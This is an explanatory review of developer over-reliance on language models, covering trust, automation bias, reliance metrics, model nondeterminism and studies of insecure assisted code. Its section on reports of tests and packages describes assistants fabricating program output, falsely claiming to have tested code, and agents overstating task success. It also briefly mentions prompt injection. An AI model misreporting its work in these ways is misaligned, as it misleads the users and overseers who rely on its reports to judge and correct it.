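# Developer over-reliance on language models and training in adversarial testing

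## What does it mean to over-rely on a language model?

Over-reliance on a language model means using its output where that output is wrong. A language model is a program that predicts text, and its makers train it further to follow instructions. Many software engineers write code with a coding assistant, which suggests, explains or edits code while the developer decides what to keep, or with a coding agent, which edits files, runs commands and reads the results over many steps. Others build products that call a model while they run, such as a program that sorts customers' messages or answers questions about a contract. In both cases, a wrong output causes harm when a person or another program acts on it.

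Research on over-reliance predates language models. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) traces its vocabulary to a 1997 typology by Parasuraman and Riley, which distinguished "misuse" of automation (relying on it too much) from "disuse" (relying on it too little). Studies of how people take advice from AI multiplied around 2020, mostly using systems that gave one short answer, such as a label or a yes or no. Much of the difficulty of studying over-reliance on language models comes from applying those methods to a tool that produces pages of text or code.

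### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model uses the request and the answer so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software around the model then picks one token according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, and adds it to the text. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely one.

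The probabilities come from training. First the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, much of it code. Then its makers train it to follow instructions, using example answers, people's ratings of its answers and, for code, automatic tests. This training makes right answers more likely but doesn't guarantee that any particular answer is right. It can also make a wrong answer sound right, because, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, human raters often prefer confident-sounding answers whether or not they are correct.

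A language model answers using only what it learned in training and the text in its context window, which is the text it can process at once. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list windows of one million tokens for the company's newest models. Even with a window that long, a file that the coding assistant did not load, or a convention that the team agreed on in a meeting, cannot affect the answer unless it is in the window or the model learned it in training.

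Because a language model samples its output, the same request can produce different answers, and with code the differences go beyond wording. *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023) compared programs that ChatGPT produced from identical instructions, on three standard sets of programming problems, and found that their correctness, test results and structure all varied significantly. This makes models harder to evaluate, because a security flaw in one sample may be typical of the model or due to chance. *The Illusion of Safety* (2026), which compared C++ code written by people and by models, therefore took three independent solutions from each model for every task.

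Setting the temperature to 0 does not remove the variation. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition matters. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it returns 0, but if it does the subtraction first, it returns 0.1. A provider's server handles many customers' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the server adds. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines, identifies changes in batch size as the main reason nearly all model services give varying results. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny numerical difference can change which one the model picks, and the answers then diverge. Some providers have also begun to withdraw the temperature setting. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error if a developer changes the temperature from its default,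 and Anthropic warns that Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, can too.

This variation affects the two kinds of developer differently. Once a developer accepts code from a model, that code stops varying. The developer can read and test it like any other code, and the verdict holds until somebody edits it or something around it changes. When a developer's product calls a model, every customer request produces a newly sampled output, and the developer will never see most of them. This developer has to accept or reject in advance the combination of the model, the instructions sent with each request, and any checks on the output before it reaches the customer.

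### Trust, reliance and automation bias

Trust is an attitude, the extent to which a person expects the output to be right, while reliance is the behaviour of using it. The two often occur together, but a developer with a deadline may paste in code they aren't sure is right, and another may trust an assistant and still write the payment module by hand. Ibrahim and colleagues list several motives for reliance besides trust, including saving time, reducing workload and finding out what the tool can do.

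Software engineering researchers have been careless about the difference. In *On the need to rethink trust in AI assistants for software development*, Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2026) object that research on AI assistants tends to equate trust with the likelihood that a developer accepts generated content. They reviewed 2,670 papers published in leading software engineering conferences and journals from 2022 to 2024. Of these, 58 mentioned trust in the title or abstract, three of the 58 defined it, and one referred to an established model of it. *Mapping the Trust Terrain* (2025), which reviewed 88 papers and surveyed 25 experts, also found no clear concepts of trust and distrust in this field.

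If acceptance counts as trust, then a tool that gets more of its bad suggestions accepted has "increased trust". A careful developer with an excellent assistant and a careless developer with a mediocre one would both have high acceptance rates. Some of the work that Baltes and colleagues criticise had co-authors from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, companies that gain when developers adopt their tools. According to the review, acceptance data can still serve as a rough proxy when researchers compare two designs of the same tool, and a developer's own record of acceptances can help to form their view of the tool's ability.

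Acceptance does not show whether a developer's trust fits the tool. To assess that, Baltes and colleagues point to Lee and See's 2004 model of trust in automation. In this model, calibration is how closely a person's trust matches what the system can do, resolution is how much that trust changes when the capability changes, and specificity is how finely the person distinguishes between systems and situations. A developer who trusts an assistant as much to migrate a live database as to sort a list has trust of low specificity, which may be about right on average but wrong for both tasks.

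In terms of behaviour, over-reliance is using output that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting output that is right. Calibrated reliance means relying on output more where it is more often right. A developer can be calibrated and still accept some bad code, since no one can spot every error.

One well-studied source of over-reliance is automation bias. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of AI risks by an international group of experts, describes it as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. It produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, such as when a developer merges a faulty fix that the assistant proposed. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, the assistant reviews a change without flagging an unprotected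 database query, and the developer, who would otherwise have looked for one, does not. The formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, which *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes in a study of hiring, attributes both errors to people using automated cues as a shortcut instead of seeking and weighing information themselves.

An experiment in medicine measured both errors: following a tool's wrong advice and missing problems it doesn't flag. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants wrote prescriptions with software that raised alerts about possible mistakes. Correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect decision support raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to raise an alert, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than they did with no decision support. Prescribing alerts are very different from language models, and the *International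 AI Safety Report* notes that the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. But the distinction between the two errors also applies to code. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) even applies it to models themselves, examining whether a language model that audits code for vulnerabilities relies too heavily on a scanning tool's assurances.

Errors of omission are hard to measure. A log of accepted suggestions records the faulty fix that a developer merged, but not the check that the developer skipped because the assistant raised no warning.

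### Two rates and an example

Two rates describe how a person handles outputs that are plainly right or wrong:

$$\text{over-reliance rate} = \frac{\text{wrong outputs accepted}}{\text{all wrong outputs}}$$

$$\text{under-reliance rate} = \frac{\text{right outputs rejected}}{\text{all right outputs}}$$

In a hypothetical case, an assistant makes 100 suggestions, 80 right and 20 wrong, and two developers each review all of them.

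| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions accepted (of 80) | 76 | 48 |
| Wrong suggestions accepted (of 20) | 12 | 12 |
| Over-reliance rate | 12/20 = 60% | 12/20 = 60% |
| Under-reliance rate | 4/80 = 5% | 32/80 = 40% |
| Share of all suggestions accepted | 88% | 60% |
| Wrong share of the accepted code | 12/88 = 13.6% | 12/60 = 20% |

A and B each catch eight errors, even though B seems more careful, accepts far fewer suggestions, and might well report less trust in a survey. B accepts 60% of the right suggestions and 60% of the wrong ones, so the code B keeps has the same error rate as the code the assistant offered. B also rejects 28 more good suggestions than A does. A does distinguish right suggestions from wrong ones, though poorly, and still accepts more than half of the wrong ones.

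Neither the over-reliance rate nor the under-reliance rate means much alone, because a developer who accepts every suggestion has an under-reliance rate of zero and one who rejects every suggestion has an over-reliance rate of zero. An attempt to reduce over-reliance may simply make developers reject more suggestions, including correct ones, and this would look like success in a study that reports only how much they accept.

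The rates also don't measure how many errors get through, since that depends on the model. If the assistant improves to 95 right suggestions in 100 and A's over-reliance rate stays at 60%, three errors pass instead of twelve. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that better models won't necessarily solve the problem, because a more capable system's output looks more convincing, which makes its errors harder to detect. That may be so, but even if A accepted all five remaining errors, that would still be fewer than twelve. The total harm would grow only if developers also accepted much more generated code than before, or if the remaining errors were more serious.

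In a product that calls a model, the program accepts or rejects each answer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a tool answers 10,000 customer messages a day and gets 200 wrong. An automatic check holds back 50 of the wrong answers and 490 of the 9,800 right ones, and nobody reviews individual answers. The product has an over-reliance rate of 75%, because 150 of the 200 wrong answers get through, and an under-reliance rate of 5%, because the check holds back 490 right ones.

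Published figures may not be comparable, because researchers use the same names for different fractions. In most experiments, a person answers first, then sees the advice, then gives a final answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that measured over-reliance, under-reliance or both. About ten took the approach used here. Another ten looked only at cases where the person's first answer differed from the advice, on the grounds that advice has not misled a person who would have made the same mistake without it. The review's appendix calculates over-reliance as the number of correct first answers that people changed to wrong ones after seeing the advice, divided by the number of cases of initial disagreement.

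Papers that measure over-reliance differently can report very different rates for the same behavior. Suppose developer A solves all 100 problems before seeing the suggestions. On the 20 problems where the suggestion is wrong, A first makes the same mistake on five and gets the other 15 right, but then switches to the wrong suggestion on seven of those 15. A ends up with 12 wrong answers out of 20, which one paper could report as 60%. On the 80 problems where the suggestion is right, A's first answer is wrong on 20. A's first answer therefore differs from the suggestion on 35 problems, and A makes a harmful switch on seven of them, which another paper could report as 20%.

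Which fraction is better depends on the question. To learn whether the tool made the developer worse, one needs to know what the developer would have done without it. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) uses that comparison to define over-reliance as following advice that is worse than the answer the person would have reached alone. For software, the plain rate is more practical, because developers seldom write the same code twice, and a mistake the developer would have made anyway still reaches the customer.

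### When the output is long and partly right

Both rates assume that each output is either right or wrong and that the developer either accepts or rejects it. That is roughly true of a one-line completion, but not of a coding agent's change to thirty files. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the older measures do not work for this kind of output.

Over-reliance is hard to measure partly because the result depends on the unit counted. Suppose a model writes ten functions of forty lines, each with one faulty line. A developer who throws them all away has made no mistake if we count by function, since all ten are wrong, but has an under-reliance rate of 100% if we count by line, since 390 of the 400 lines are right. Most developers would instead keep a function, repair part of it and perhaps miss the fault, and the formulas don't specify whether that counts as acceptance.

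A model's influence also builds up over many turns, and Ibrahim and colleagues stress that it affects how a problem is framed as well as the text of a solution. A developer may reject every line the model proposes and still use its idea of how to store the data. If that idea is bad, the developer has over-relied on the model, even though the log contains a series of rejections.

It is also not always clear whether an answer is correct. Programming is one of the easier fields to judge because it has tests and specifications, and Ibrahim and colleagues count it among the fields with established standards. But while a developer can check whether a function returns the right value, it is harder to establish, when deciding whether to use the code, that it is secure or that another team will be able to maintain it in two years. The existing evidence is of limited use here because, according to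 Raees and Papangelis, researchers have mostly tried these metrics on classification tasks with a fixed right answer. Of the 22 studies they reviewed, 20 used novices, on tasks such as identifying birds or judging hotel reviews.

Ibrahim and colleagues propose several replacements. One is to compare the model's text with what the user finally keeps, by counting edits or by scoring how similar each sentence and paragraph is in meaning. This is useful, but a developer who renames every variable and leaves the bug in place will look independent. Another is to track whether the user verifies the output, such as by opening the source or running the test. A third is to plant known errors and plot how often people rely on outputs against how often those outputs are correct. For code, planted errors seem the most promising because the researcher knows where the faults are and can compute both rates,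 although the task is artificial.

One proposal is to judge reliance by outcomes. Someone who relies on the model has relied appropriately if they reach the desired result and over-relied if they don't. Someone who fails without the model has under-relied if only the model would have brought success. This definition can handle partly correct output because nobody has to assess each line, but it also makes the judgment depend partly on luck. A developer who ships unread code that happens to work counts as relying appropriately, while one who reviews the code carefully but misses an obscure fault counts as over-relying.

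Outcomes in software have another drawback, which Baltes and colleagues discuss in relation to incentives. Bugs and security holes appear late and often harm users or create work for reviewers and security staff, and by then the developer who accepted the code may have left the company. Baltes and colleagues also use the term "trust laundering" for cases where weak trust in a model's output turns into, or is replaced by, stronger trust in the surrounding checks, such as tests and code review. A developer who trusts those checks to catch mistakes may accept a suggestion without having formed any opinion of it. Whether that is over-reliance depends on whether the checks do catch the mistakes, so a study that counts wrong code at acceptance and one that counts it at release can reach different conclusions about the same team.

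Ibrahim and colleagues concede that there is still little direct evidence of harm from over-reliance on language models, and they attribute this partly to the lack of valid measures. That is plausible, but the evidence could also be thin because the problem is smaller than they fear, and only better measurement can distinguish the two explanations.

Any such measurement requires someone to know which outputs are wrong. Calibrated reliance also requires a fair idea beforehand of where wrong outputs are likely. A model's failure boundary is the set of conditions at which its error rate on a task rises above what the developer can accept. Adversarial testing means choosing inputs to make a system fail in order to find its limits. Red-teaming is adversarial testing in which the tester acts as a hostile or careless user of the whole system.

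## What do engineers get wrong about how language models behave?

To predict where a language model's output is likely to be wrong, developers need a mental model, or a working idea of how the system behaves. They usually base it on experience with ordinary software, which does the same thing every time, and with colleagues, whose skills and habits they have learned to judge. That experience gives them several expectations about language models that sound sensible but are often wrong.

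### Success on hard tasks and failure on easy ones

A language model may fail at a task that looks easy to a person, even if it succeeds at a harder one. Engineers may not expect this because people's skills build on each other, so a colleague who can design a distributed database can surely write a loop that adds up a column. A language model learns from a mass of text rather than working its way up from the basics.

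In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured how people make this inference. They asked members of the public how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and let them revise their estimate. The 16,347 questions came from 79 tasks in two standard test collections, covering school subjects, law, business and puzzles designed to be hard for models. For most random pairs of questions, people didn't revise their estimate at all, so the researchers trained BERT, a small, older language model, to find pairs where people would, and concentrated the survey on those. They collected 18,972 examples.

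People generalised in a fairly regular way, and BERT predicted which pairs of questions would change their estimates with an AUC of 0.81. The AUC is the probability that a predictor scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People gave more weight to failures than to successes, as one would when judging a person. If the model got a basic question about colour right, they were unlikely to change their view of whether it could answer a hard chemistry question, but they were more likely to if it got the basic question wrong.

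Vafa and colleagues then scored eight models on how well these beliefs matched what the models could do:

$$\ell_\alpha(y,b) = yb + \alpha(1-y)(1-b)$$

Here *b* is the estimated belief that the model will answer a question correctly, *y* is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and α is the weight on wrong answers. A person who applies that weight uses the model only when *b* is at least α/(1+α), which is 50% when α = 1 and 99% when α = 99. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at the 50% threshold (0.569) and the worst at 99% (0.379). Vafa and colleagues conclude that when mistakes are serious, a more capable model can do worse on the cases people choose for it.

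They illustrate this with two imaginary models. Both answer every arithmetic question correctly, and one can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who sees the stronger model do multivariable calculus gives it all their mathematics, including the single-variable problems it gets wrong. The weaker model makes no mistakes because it is given only arithmetic.

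The measured reversal is small, though. At the 99% threshold, all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392. The score at that threshold depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the model on questions it got wrong, and that doubt was nearly the same for every model. The beliefs used in the scoring also came from BERT, and respondents saw only one answer from an unnamed model. The individual failures are harder to dismiss. Llama-2 70B calculated an economic quantity correctly and then failed a basic sum. It also tracked football players swapping positions in one puzzle but not in a nearly identical one.

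Newer models show the same unevenness. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), from Google DeepMind, tested models on simple tasks, such as counting, that had been made longer without requiring harder reasoning. The models often failed. They also failed well-known puzzles that the researchers had altered to make the answer trivial, even when they could solve problems with the same logic but a different description. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 9 of 85 visual problems (10.6%), such as counting the tangled loops in a picture, and Claude Fable 5, a strong coding model, solved 3.5%. Three people averaged 96.1%.

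*Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) describes a bug in Django, a Python web framework, in which a formatting function lost digits from decimal numbers. The fix is one line. Three coding agents failed to make it, while an agent using Claude 4 Sonnet succeeded with a single edit. The task may not have been easy, since a one-line fix can be hard to find. More generally, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that models excel at generating code and converting syntax but do poorly at restructuring code across several files, which human developers handle more naturally.

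On average, models still do worse on harder tasks. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on planning and optimisation problems, an agent did substantially better on the tasks labelled easy than on the rest. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) found that properties of the repository, the request and the correct fix predict whether agents succeed. Developers are therefore right to expect more from a model on easier tasks, but it is a mistake to leave the easy part unchecked because the model managed the hard part.

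### One good run

A coding agent that succeeds at a task once may fail at it the next time. It samples thousands of tokens in a single run, and an early difference can change which files it opens and what it tries next. Developers are used to functions that keep passing a test until somebody changes something, so they reasonably treat one successful demonstration as close to proof.

*AgentLens* (2026) ran the same agent five times on 32 test cases, using a mid-range model chosen to expose variation. The agent passed 15 cases every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. Its overall score hardly changed, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale. An agent's average can be stable even when its results on half the cases vary from run to run. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), a Claude Sonnet agent passed 24 tasks at least once in five runs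 but only 12 of them every time. *SWE Atlas* (2026) found that many models' scores were two to three times lower when it counted only tasks solved in all three runs rather than in at least one.

A good start may not mean that an agent will finish its task. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) tested whether automatic predictors could use the first 20,000 tokens of a run to predict its outcome, on tasks that agents solved in some runs but not others. The AUC was between 0.49 and 0.51, no better than chance. An experienced developer might notice something that these predictors missed, but the study provides no evidence that they would.

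Suppose a developer writes a prompt that turns postal addresses into structured data, tries it once, and gets a correct result. If the prompt works 90% of the time, nine in ten developers would see that result, but a product that handles 1,000 addresses a day would get about 100 of them wrong. Even five tests in a row would all succeed 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

Developers make the same error when they choose tools. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that detecting a two-point improvement in the success rate on a standard set of 500 coding tasks takes about nine runs of the whole set, and detecting a one-point improvement takes about 36. A developer who switches assistants because the new one fixed a bug the old one missed therefore has very little evidence about which is better.

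### Fluent, long and confident answers

A language model can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. People, by contrast, usually hesitate when they don't know the answer, and they normally need some knowledge of a subject to explain it in detail. Ordinary software also makes many failures visible, for instance by stopping with an error when a file is missing.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. Participants read a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers compared participants' estimates with the models' internal confidence,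 which they took from token probabilities. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability of the chosen letter. For trivia, it was the probability that the model gave to "true" when asked whether its answer was true.

The models' internal confidence separated right from wrong answers moderately well, with AUCs of 0.75 for the two multiple-choice models and 0.78 for the trivia model. People who read the models' normal explanations scored only 0.59 or 0.60 in all three cases, so the explanations conveyed very little of this information about likely errors. Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

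A second experiment varied the wording and length of the explanations. People gave lower estimates when the model wrote that it was not sure. They gave higher estimates when the explanations were longer, but the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a statement of how sure it was.

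The study probably makes people look worse than they would at work. The researchers chose questions on which the models were often unsure, so that only 50% to 63% of the answers were right, and most participants knew little about the academic subjects. A developer reading code in a familiar language has more knowledge to check an answer against, but one using an unfamiliar library is in much the same position as the participants. Suppose the developer asks how to make the library retry failed network requests, and the assistant recommends a setting that doesn't exist, with three paragraphs on how it spaces out the retries. The explanation may be a good account of retrying in general, but its quality is no evidence that the library has the setting.

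A model's own answer about whether it can do a task is also unreliable. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that the models it tested were overconfident about which tasks they could solve. They were still overconfident after repeated failures, although some, particularly Claude models, became much less so.

### Reports of tests, reasoning and packages

When a model's answer includes the line "42 tests passed", the model has generated it token by token like the rest of the answer, whereas a test program prints that line after running the tests. If a tool ran the tests and put the results in the context window, the model's version will often be accurate, but it is not guaranteed to be.

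*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) examines public chat logs from 2023 and 2024. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and could not execute code, open web pages or remember earlier sessions. Among 11,429 conversations involving Python, the researchers identified 450 in which the user seemed to assume an ability the assistant lacked. In 221 of these, the user seemed to assume it could access the web, and in 84, that it could run code.

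In one conversation, a user listed eleven numbers and asked which of them added up to 389. The assistant wrote a Python script and, without running it, added a block labelled as output with two combinations. Both add up to 389, but one includes a 6 and the other a 14, neither of which was on the user's list. Another user asked the assistant to test some code before handing it over, and it replied that it had tested the code on another website. By a rough automatic count, the assistant stated plainly that it couldn't do something in only 30.7% of the 450 conversations.

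The researchers inferred users' beliefs from the requests in the logs, and some of those inferences may be wrong. Someone who asks a chat assistant to run a program may be testing it, or may have pasted in a homework question that contains the request. The 450 conversations also can't show how common the misunderstanding was, because the language models that screened the logs may have missed some cases.

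Coding agents can run tests, so their reports are more believable, but some are still false. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) collected cases in which a user challenged an agent's claim and the agent then admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported. Overstated success accounted for 69.3% of these cases. One agent reported that it had fixed a database's setup, but its code for creating the tables discarded every database command. Because the collection contains only claims that users caught, it can't show how often agents misreport their work.

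*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 20,574 coding sessions in which 22.58% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour were inaccurate self-reports. The share of all sessions that contained an inaccurate self-report could be far lower. Anthropic tests its models for false claims of completion, and OpenAI lists overclaiming success among the misaligned behaviours of GPT-5.6.

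*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity* cites work from 2023 and 2025 showing that a model's explanation of its reasoning can omit what drove its answer. This includes the intermediate steps that many models write out before they answer, which a developer may read like a debugger's trace of a running program. If a developer asks why an assistant chose one sorting method over another, the reply may justify the choice well without giving the actual reason for it.

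Generated code also contains implicit claims about the world. A line that installs a package (ready-made code from a public registry) implies that the package exists. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave five models about 40,000 programming prompts each and checked the packages they named against the main registries for Python and JavaScript. Depending on the model, between 3.6% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.0% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the package mentions referred to packages that did not exist when the model wrote the answer. Between 2.2% and 3.4% of answers contained at least one invented package.

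The prompts came from a 2024 study by Spracklen and colleagues, in which commercial models invented an average of 5.2% of package names and open-source models 21.7%. The one open model in Churilov's test did about as well as the commercial ones, and much better than the 2024 average for open-source models. But the best model in Churilov's test did no better than the best in the 2024 study, which invented 3.59%. Churilov ran OpenAI's model at its lowest reasoning setting and Anthropic's without extended reasoning, and none of the five models tested was its maker's most powerful. Churilov's rates may therefore overstate the problem for a developer with the best tools.

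An invented name usually causes a harmless error when the developer tries to install it. But an attacker can register the name first and fill the package with malicious code, a technique called slopsquatting. All five models invented the same 104 names, so one registration could catch users of several companies' models. Such registrations seem rare so far. Churilov found that about 1% of the invented names were registered within six months. Churilov also found that at least 23 names the models suggested had previously belonged to malicious packages that the registries removed.

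### Instructions in the prompt

A programmer can write a function that rejects anything other than a whole number from 1 to 5. If the same programmer writes "reply only with a whole number from 1 to 5" in a prompt, the instruction goes into the context window with all the other text. It makes a suitable reply much more likely, but the model has no separate mechanism that blocks an unsuitable one.

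Five users in the chat logs typed some form of "clear" to reset the conversation, as they might in a command window. The assistant usually treated this as an ordinary message, in one case replying "Understood!" and offering further help. The earlier conversation remained, and the assistant never explained that there was no such command.

Whether a model follows an instruction also depends on how the instruction is worded. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compared models' scores on a standard instruction-following test with a stricter score based on slight variations of the same prompts. The score dropped by 18.3% for GPT-5, the most reliable model, and by 61.8% for the worst affected, a small model. Models with higher standard scores were not always more reliable.

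Whether a model follows an instruction can also depend on the rest of the task. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) told models to answer in a particular language and gave them increasingly difficult problems. The models trained to reason step by step switched languages more often as the problems got harder, while the others remained fairly stable. Two of the reasoning models that struggled were small, so the exact rates are weak evidence about leading models. Still, a developer who tests an instruction only on easy inputs could miss this failure.

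Suppose a developer instructs a model to label each customer message with a number from 1 to 5, and 99.5% of its replies follow the instruction. With 10,000 messages a day, 50 replies will break the rule. The developer can enforce the rule with ordinary code that checks each reply and rejects any that break it. Similarly, a coding agent instructed not to change the production database can still do so unless its account lacks permission to write to the database.

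Instructions and data share the context window, so when text in a web page or a customer's message reads like an instruction, the model may wrongly treat it as one. This problem is called prompt injection.

### Does a poor mental model cause over-trust?

The evidence that explaining how models work makes developers more careful is weaker than one might expect. Such explanations should help if developers trust models too much because of these mistaken expectations. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) suggests something similar, that users often trust plausible wording instead of checking it, especially when they don't know how a model produces its answers.

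Some of the evidence comes from surveys outside software. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) describes a study in which people who knew more about AI trusted medical AI less, while those with better general digital skills trusted it more. Another study, conducted in the United States, Spain and Chile, found no direct effect of AI literacy on trust in AI-generated news. Both studies concern attitudes, so they can't show whether people who understand AI accept fewer wrong answers.

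*Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) cites a finding that early-career developers accept more suggestions than senior developers. Senior developers may have better mental models of the assistant, but they also know more about code and can spot a bad suggestion without knowing how the assistant works. Acceptance rates alone don't distinguish between these explanations.

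O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, examined trust and checking in 527 written accounts by researchers who program. Less experienced programmers had more confidence in the tool than in themselves, while experienced programmers had more confidence in themselves. But the checks they described hardly varied with experience. Just over half of the accounts mentioned running the code, 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% mentioned review by another person. Nor did the checks reliably differ between respondents who felt sure of their ability to evaluate the output and those who felt less sure. The accounts are self-reported, each covers a single episode, and programming experience is not the same as understanding language models. Still, the results suggest that trust can vary a good deal while checking stays the same.

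Few studies that measure both how well developers understand language models and how often they accept wrong code are easy to find. *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (2025) reports that some scientists misunderstood the models, but leaves for later research how this relates to their checking of code. It also suggests that some users may fully understand that models make mistakes but overestimate their own ability to notice them. Better knowledge of models would do little to help those users catch errors.

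The experiment by Steyvers and colleagues is a partial test. When the researchers selected responses in which the wording of the explanation matched the model's internal confidence, people were better at judging which answers were right. But they did no better than before when they had to answer the multiple-choice questions themselves, as they mostly lacked the knowledge to replace a wrong answer. The result might be different for code, because a developer can often run a test or read the documentation, but a developer who recognises a doubtful answer still has to check it.

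The assistant's behaviour may also reinforce a user's wrong mental model. In the chat logs, counting each internet address as one user, 18% of the users who assumed web access did so in more than one conversation, while nobody who asked for a picture or other non-text output did so twice. The assistant often refused requests for pictures, and it can't easily fake one in text, but it can invent a summary of a web page that the user never checks. O'Brien and colleagues point out that people whose requests visibly failed may instead have stopped using the assistant.

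Expertise doesn't remove the problem. The research organisation METR found that experienced developers and outside experts both wrongly forecast how AI tools would affect the developers' speed. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) cites two findings that aren't specifically about experts. In a test by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, people predicted GPT-4's successes only marginally better than chance, and in other work, predictions became less reliable as AI systems became more capable.

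A developer who knows that a model samples tokens can expect mistakes, but won't know which function contains one. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use well if people can't find out where it is reliable. Knowing how a particular model performs on a particular task should therefore help most, and experiments that teach people a system's failure patterns test more directly whether such knowledge helps.

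## How often do developers accept output that is wrong?

To calculate an over-reliance rate, researchers must record which wrong outputs each developer saw and which they accepted, and few have done so. Most have instead compared finished programs by people who had an assistant with programs by people who didn't. This comparison measures over-reliance only indirectly, because a flaw in a finished program may come from the assistant or from the developer.

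Most of these studies count security flaws. Insecure code usually works, so a developer who runs it sees the correct result, and the flaw remains unless someone looks for it. Researchers were also worried because Pearce and colleagues reported in 2022 that, in situations where security mattered, about 40% of the suggestions from GitHub Copilot, a popular coding assistant, contained weaknesses. That figure doesn't account for developers editing or rejecting suggestions.

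### Two early experiments

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people up to two hours to solve short programming problems, each of which left room for a security mistake. Two-thirds were undergraduates, 19% graduate students and 15% professionals. Thirty-three had an AI assistant and 14 did not, and everyone could search the web. The assistant used codex-davinci-002, an OpenAI model for code, and appeared in a separate panel from which participants could copy answers into their programs.

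The assisted group did worse on most of the five tasks the researchers analysed. When asked to encrypt and decrypt a message, 51% of the assisted participants wrote insecure code, compared with 21% of the others. Some used ciphers that swap one letter for another. Another task was to add a student's name and age to a database. Twelve of the 33 assisted participants, compared with one of the 14 others, left their code open to SQL injection, in which someone types a database command where the program expects a name and the database runs it.

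Those two differences were statistically significant. On two other tasks, signing a message and restricting a program to files in one folder, the assisted group wrote secure answers less often (3% against 22%, and 9% against 29%), but in groups this small the gaps could be due to chance. The fifth task, in the language C, gave mixed results.

When participants rated the security of their own answers, the assisted group gave higher ratings on average than the unassisted group on every task. Within the assisted group, people who wrote secure answers trusted the assistant less. On the file task, their average trust rating was 1.3, compared with 3.9 for those whose answers were insecure. This is weak evidence that distrust protects developers, because the percentages imply that the 1.3 comes from three people, and the matching figure for the signing task from one. Prior knowledge could also explain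 both the distrust and the secure answers, since someone who already knows how to restrict a file path will write a secure answer and notice that the assistant's answer is poor.

The recordings show how participants came to accept wrong answers. One received signing code that was insecure but worked, apart from a missing line that loads a library. The participant worked out from the error messages which library was needed, wrote tests, and submitted the code when they passed. Another asked for a function that would refuse to open files outside a folder called "/safedir". The participant accepted a function that checked only whether the path began with that name, so it would also allow a path such as "/safedir/../secrets", which leads outside the folder. A third, unsure about the rules for an encryption key, said, "I will test this later but I'll trust my AI for now".

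On the database task, participants without security experience copied 25% of the assistant's outputs into their programs, and those with security experience copied 7%. On the signing and file tasks, experience made almost no difference. These percentages include both correct and incorrect outputs, and participants often rephrased a request several times before they got an answer they liked, so the percentages don't measure over-reliance.

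Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) reached a milder conclusion in *Lost at C*. They gave 58 students two weeks to write 11 functions in C for a program that stores a shopping list. Half the students had an assistant that used code-cushman-001, a less powerful OpenAI model, to show short suggestions as they typed. Three of the researchers read every submission together, without knowing which group it came from, and marked the security bugs.

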